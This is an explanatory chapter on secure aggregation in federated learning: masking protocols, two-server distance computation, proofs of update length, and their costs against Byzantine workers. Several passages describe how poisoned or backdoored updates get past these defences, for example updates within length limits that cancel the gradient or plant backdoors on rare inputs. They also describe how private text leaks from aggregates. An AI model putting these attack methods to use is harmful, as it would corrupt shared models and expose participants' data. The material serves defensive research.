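A server that averages updates needs only their sum, so encryption can hide the individual updates without adding noise to the result. Secure aggregation, the standard method, does this with moderate overhead, but it also prevents the server from comparing individual updates to filter out outliers.

### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for phones that Google's Gboard keyboard now uses. Its masks work like the pairwise noise in the previous section, where one worker in each pair adds a random number and the other subtracts it, except that all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number.

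Suppose that three workers have the values 4, 7 and 2, and that numbers wrap around at 100. Workers 1 and 2 share the mask 38, workers 1 and 3 share 91, and workers 2 and 3 share 56. The worker listed first in each pair adds the mask:

- Worker 1 sends 4 + 38 + 91 = 133, which wraps around to 33.
- Worker 2 sends 7 − 38 + 56 = 25.
- Worker 3 sends 2 − 91 − 56 = −145, which wraps around to 55.

The three messages add up to 113, which wraps around to 13, the correct sum. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so each message is too, and it reveals nothing on its own. Each pair agrees on a shared seed through a standard key exchange, then computes its masks from that seed.

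If worker 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the other two messages add up to 58 instead of 11, because the masks 91 and 56 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each worker splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other worker. The server can collect enough shares to reconstruct the missing worker's masks and remove them.

This creates a new risk, because if worker 3 was only slow and its 55 arrives later, the server could remove the masks from it and read the 2. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) had already solved this problem with a second mask that each worker chooses alone. The other workers help to reconstruct either a worker's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

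The 2017 tests used updates with 100,000 parameters. The table gives computing time per round:

| Workers | One worker | Server, nobody drops out | Server, 10% drop out | Server, 30% drop out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.8 s | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

Dropouts add a lot of computation because the server must recompute every mask that a missing worker shared with a remaining one. With 50 of 500 workers missing, that is 22,500 masks of 100,000 numbers each. In a test between distant data centres with almost no dropouts, a round took 15 seconds with 500 workers and 28 seconds with 1,000, and each worker transferred about 1 megabyte.

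Each worker's overhead in this protocol grows in proportion to the number of workers. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced that growth to a power of the logarithm of the number of workers.

### What the server can no longer check

The masked values of workers 1 and 3 are 33 and 55, which differ by 22, while the true values differ by 2. Medians, distances and scores computed from masked updates are meaningless for the same reason.

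Encryption also hides bad updates. If worker 3 enters 42 instead of 2, it sends 95, which looks no more suspicious than 55, and the sum becomes 53. The wrap-around number does not limit the damage much, because it must exceed the largest legitimate sum. With 1,000 workers, one worker can enter a value about 1,000 times the maximum permitted for each worker.

Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol does not check the values workers submit. If the result is obviously wrong, the server can repeat the round with other workers, but a worker that only doubles its values is hard to detect. They considered having each worker prove that its values were in range, but with the methods available in 2017, a single proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

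### Two servers that compute distances

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) divides the server's job between two servers that must not cooperate to read the data. Each worker splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to the update, and sends one to each server.

Suppose one worker splits 3 into 10 and −7, and another splits 5 into −2 and 7. The first server receives 10 and −2 and computes the difference, 12. The second receives −7 and 7 and computes −14. These are shares of the true difference, z = 12 − 14 = −2, which neither server knows.

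A distance also requires squaring z. For this the servers use two random numbers a and b and their product c, which they have in advance, also only as shares. They reveal z − a and z − b to each other and apply the identity

z² = c + (z − a) · b + (z − b) · a + (z − a)(z − b)

With a = 5, b = 3 and c = 15, the revealed numbers are −7 and −5, and the formula gives 15 − 21 − 25 + 35 = 4. Since a, b and c appear only multiplied by known numbers, each server can compute its own share of the result. The second server learns the total squared distance only after the servers have done this for every parameter and added up their shares.

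The second server runs Krum, MultiKrum or another distance-based rule on these distances. The two servers then compute the weighted sum of the selected updates, and only the first server receives this sum. The output is exactly what the rule would produce without encryption.

The distances reveal little by themselves, but they can expose a worker's update if the second server cooperates with other workers. Suppose one worker sends all zeros and another sends zeros except for a 1 in the kth parameter. Their squared distances to a victim's update v differ by 2vₖ − 1, which reveals vₖ. He and colleagues assume that the servers have no incentive to cooperate with workers.

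Workers spend at most twice as long uploading as they would without protection. The overhead was moderate in a test that used Krum with five workers and a network of 1.2 million parameters. But Krum compares every pair of workers, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five workers to 4,950 with a hundred. For the same network, a hundred workers would require about 6 billion secure squarings per round.

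### Proving that a hidden update is short

A single server can keep the masks and still enforce a length limit. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

1. The server announces a limit on the length of updates, and honest workers clip theirs to meet it.
2. Each worker sends its masked update together with a commitment, an encoding that hides the update but prevents the worker from changing it later.
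3. The worker proves that the committed update is within the limit.
4. The server rejects any worker whose proof fails and adds up the rest.

The server must also check that the masks cancel, because even a worker with a good update could ruin the sum by using inconsistent masks. The server sets the limit on update length at 1.5 times the median of the lengths that workers report. It does not have to verify these reports, since a minority of false ones cannot move the median far.

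*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the workers check one another's updates. Each worker splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into shares for all the others. They verify the proof jointly without seeing the update, and an error-correcting code lets the server recover the correct result even if some workers send false results. This works if fewer than about a third of the workers are malicious. With 100 workers, 10 of which sent poisoned updates, a round on MNIST took 2.4 seconds, and accuracy matched that of training without poisoning.

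EIFFeL can check each update on its own with any public test made up of additions and multiplications, including a comparison with an update computed from trusted data. But neither system can compare one worker's update with another's, so neither can run Krum or a median.

### Why a short update can still do harm

A length proof does not restrict a vector's direction. In the earlier example with a million parameters, ten attackers among 100 workers can cancel a gradient of length 0.1 by each sending a vector of length 0.9 in the opposite direction. An honest update is about 1.005 long, so the attackers meet any length limit that honest workers meet.

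Lycklama and colleagues measured how well a limit on update size prevents backdoors, using 30 workers per round on handwritten digits and 40 on CIFAR-10. Without a limit, an attacker who took part in a single round could plant a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable limit stopped this attack. It also kept the backdoor's success rate below 10% when the attacker took part in every round but targeted common images.

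The attack did succeed on rare inputs. When the attacker took part in every round, the backdoor worked half the time on European-style sevens after 75 rounds of digit training, and on photographs of Southwest Airlines planes after 500 rounds of CIFAR-10 training. The attack also succeeded on common images with an added pixel pattern, which made them rare too.

Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to be selected repeatedly from hundreds of thousands of phones. This argument is reasonable for phones, but a hospital normally takes part in every round.

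### Small groups, trusted hardware and encrypted computation

Workers can form small groups and reveal only each group's sum, rather than a single total for all workers. The server then runs an ordinary robust rule on the group averages. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARE, a system that works this way with random groups.

The drawback, as with bucketing, is that one Byzantine worker spoils its whole group, so a median needs more than 2f groups. With 100 workers and f = 4, ten groups of ten are enough, which hides each update among ten. With f = 10, the groups can have only four members, so tolerating more Byzantine workers reduces privacy.

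Changing the groups every round creates another leak. If the pairwise sums of three workers' values are 5, 7 and 8, the values must be 2, 3 and 5. Momentum changes slowly, so a server could combine sums from successive rounds in the same way to estimate individual updates. Fixed groups avoid this, but an honest worker that shares a group with an attacker may lose its influence permanently.

Trusted hardware works with any aggregation rule. Workers encrypt their updates for an isolated part of the server's processor, which decrypts them, runs the filter and releases only the result. Remote attestation lets workers verify which program the chip is running. They must trust the program and the chip's manufacturer, but not the server's operator. In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues suggested using trusted hardware only to protect the initial key exchange, during which a dishonest server could pose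 as other workers.

Homomorphic encryption lets an ordinary processor compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is slow. Allouah and colleagues cite a trimmed mean that took more than two minutes to combine nine updates of 713,000 parameters, 110 times as long as an encrypted method without a filter took. Using only a sample of the workers cut the time to 39 seconds.

| Method | What it reveals besides the result | Who must be trustworthy | Rules it permits |
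| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise masks | nothing | enough workers, who must not help the server | average |
| Two servers | distances between updates, to one server | both servers, which must not cooperate | Krum, MultiKrum and other distance-based rules |
| Length proofs | whether each update passes; reported lengths in RoFL | as for pairwise masks | average with a length limit |
| Group sums | each group's sum | as for pairwise masks, within each group | any rule, applied to group averages |
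| Trusted hardware | nothing, if the chip is secure | the chip's manufacturer and the program's authors | any |
| Homomorphic encryption | nothing | a server that follows the protocol | any in principle; trimmed mean tested |

Masks with length proofs are the most practical choice for a large population of phones, because clipping already suits that setting. A small group of hospitals could more easily arrange for two independent organisations to run the servers, which would let them filter outliers rather than only clip updates.

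### Sending slopes instead of gradients

Krum and MultiKrum work poorly when honest workers have different data, and nearest-neighbour mixing helps. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, perform the mixing on hidden updates:

1. Each worker splits its update into shares for all the workers. They compute shares of the distances between updates, from which the server recovers the distances.
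2. The server finds the n − f nearest neighbours of each update and requests their sum in a way that hides from the workers which updates it chose. The workers first add a random vector unknown to the server, so the server cannot read the sum.
3. The server returns these sums as shares. The workers remove the random vector and repeat the distance computation on the mixed updates.
4. The server runs Krum or MultiKrum on the new distances and recovers only the selected result.

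The server learns the distances before and after mixing, but no individual update. The method requires n > 3f and n > 2(z + f), where z is the number of workers that may pool their information to spy on others. With 40 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, z can be at most 9.

Each worker's traffic is of order dn² for d parameters and n workers. With 40 workers and only 7,840 parameters, that is about 12.5 million numbers per round, ignoring constants. Egger and Bitar therefore replace the gradient with a zero-order estimate. The worker moves the model slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction and compares the losses. If a step of 0.001 gives a loss of 2.0004 forwards and 1.9996 backwards, the slope is 0.0008/0.002 = 0.4. All workers use the same directions, so each sends only its slopes. With 64 directions, a worker's update shrinks from 7,840 numbers to 64.

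They tested this on MNIST with 40 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The table gives accuracy under the *Fall of Empires* attack, which did the most damage:

| Rule | Full gradients | 64 slopes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 23.5% | 36.9% |
| Krum with mixing | 52.2% | 55.1% |
| MultiKrum | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| MultiKrum with mixing | 60.0% | 54.9% |

The slopes did about as well as full gradients overall, although 60% is poor for MNIST. The savings are much larger for language models. To fine-tune RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, each of 15 workers sent five slopes per round for 20,000 rounds. Before encryption, each worker's updates for the whole run came to 100,000 numbers, far fewer than a single full gradient. The model learned to judge whether a text is positive or negative, even though three Byzantine workers used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

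### A median without a server

Giskard, a system Touat and colleagues built, computes a coordinate-wise median without a central server. For each parameter, it searches for the median by giving the workers a trial value, and each worker answers 1 if its own value is at or below the trial value and 0 otherwise. The next trial value is lower if more than half answer 1, and higher if not.

In a small example, four honest workers hold the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, an attacker always answers 1, and the search for the median starts with the range −2 to 2. At the first trial value, 0, only the attacker answers 1, so the median must be higher. At the second, 1, three of the five workers answer 1, so the median must be lower. Four more steps narrow the range to between 0.875 and 0.9375. The attacker can lie at every step, but each lie changes the number of 1s by at most one.

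Counting suits encrypted computation because each worker makes its comparison on its own machine, and the count is just the sum of the answers. The others check that a hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by computing b(1 − b), which is zero only for those two values.

Small random committees, arranged in a tree, add up the workers' answers. Each worker gives shares of its answers to a committee at the bottom, and each committee passes its hidden subtotal up to the next. The committee at the top adds privacy noise, reveals the noisy count and chooses the next trial value. The design tolerates any f below n/4, provided that attackers choose which workers to corrupt before the committees form, since otherwise they could target the top committee.

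Touat and colleagues used a model based on their code to estimate the traffic for up to a million workers. With 10% Byzantine workers, the busiest worker would transfer 392 gigabytes if there were 1,000 workers and 2 terabytes, about five times as much, if there were a million. With a million workers, the busiest one would handle 722 times less traffic than in a design with a single committee if 1% were Byzantine, and 14 times less if 20% were.

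But these amounts are for the median of one parameter, with ten search steps. At a gigabit per second, 2 terabytes take more than four hours to transfer. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so one round for a model with a million parameters would take about 500 years. About 90% of the traffic comes from generating the noise, but even without that traffic Giskard would be far too slow to train a neural network.

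Like the median, Giskard can also lose accuracy when data differs greatly between workers. In unencrypted tests on MNIST with 25 Byzantine workers out of 100, its accuracy under the *Fall of Empires* attack was at least 93% with moderately uneven data, but 18% with very uneven data. The spectral filter CAF reached 97% on the very uneven data. Touat and colleagues consider CAF to require too much computation to run under encryption, because it repeatedly estimates the direction in which updates vary most.

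### What the result still reveals

Encryption hides the individual updates while they are being combined, but the result has to be readable. In the example with three workers, worker 1 can subtract its own 4 from the sum of 13 and learn that the other two values add up to 9. If worker 2 shares its value, worker 1 can calculate worker 3's exactly. A dishonest server could also learn a worker's value by inventing all the other workers, so the 2017 protocol needs a trusted list of identities to protect against such a server.

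The sum of the workers' updates can reveal private data even when everyone follows the protocol. Some of a language model's parameters change only if someone typed a particular word, so the server can learn from the sum that at least one worker typed it, but not which one. This protects the worker who typed an ordinary word, but if the word is a password or a patient's name, the server has still learned the secret. The attack that recovered 100 of 128 sentences from other workers used only the average update, so secure aggregation would not have stopped it. Someone with the finished model can also try to extract training data from it.

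Limiting these leaks requires adding noise to the result, as in differential privacy, but encryption reduces how much each worker has to add. If the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 1, each of 100 workers can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because nobody sees individual updates. If ten of them may be Byzantine and leave out their noise, the others need to raise theirs to 0.105.

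Giskard adds its noise to the counts instead. Touat and colleagues simulated this without encryption on handwriting data with 11,850 workers, 24% of them Byzantine. With ε = 10 for a worker's entire data, accuracy was about 91% when attackers reversed their updates, about 56 points higher than when workers added noise before a median or CAF. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack, Giskard reached 63%, compared with 16% for CAF and 10% for the median, but with ε = 100. That setting gives no meaningful protection, because one worker's data can make a result up to about 3 × 10^43 times more likely.
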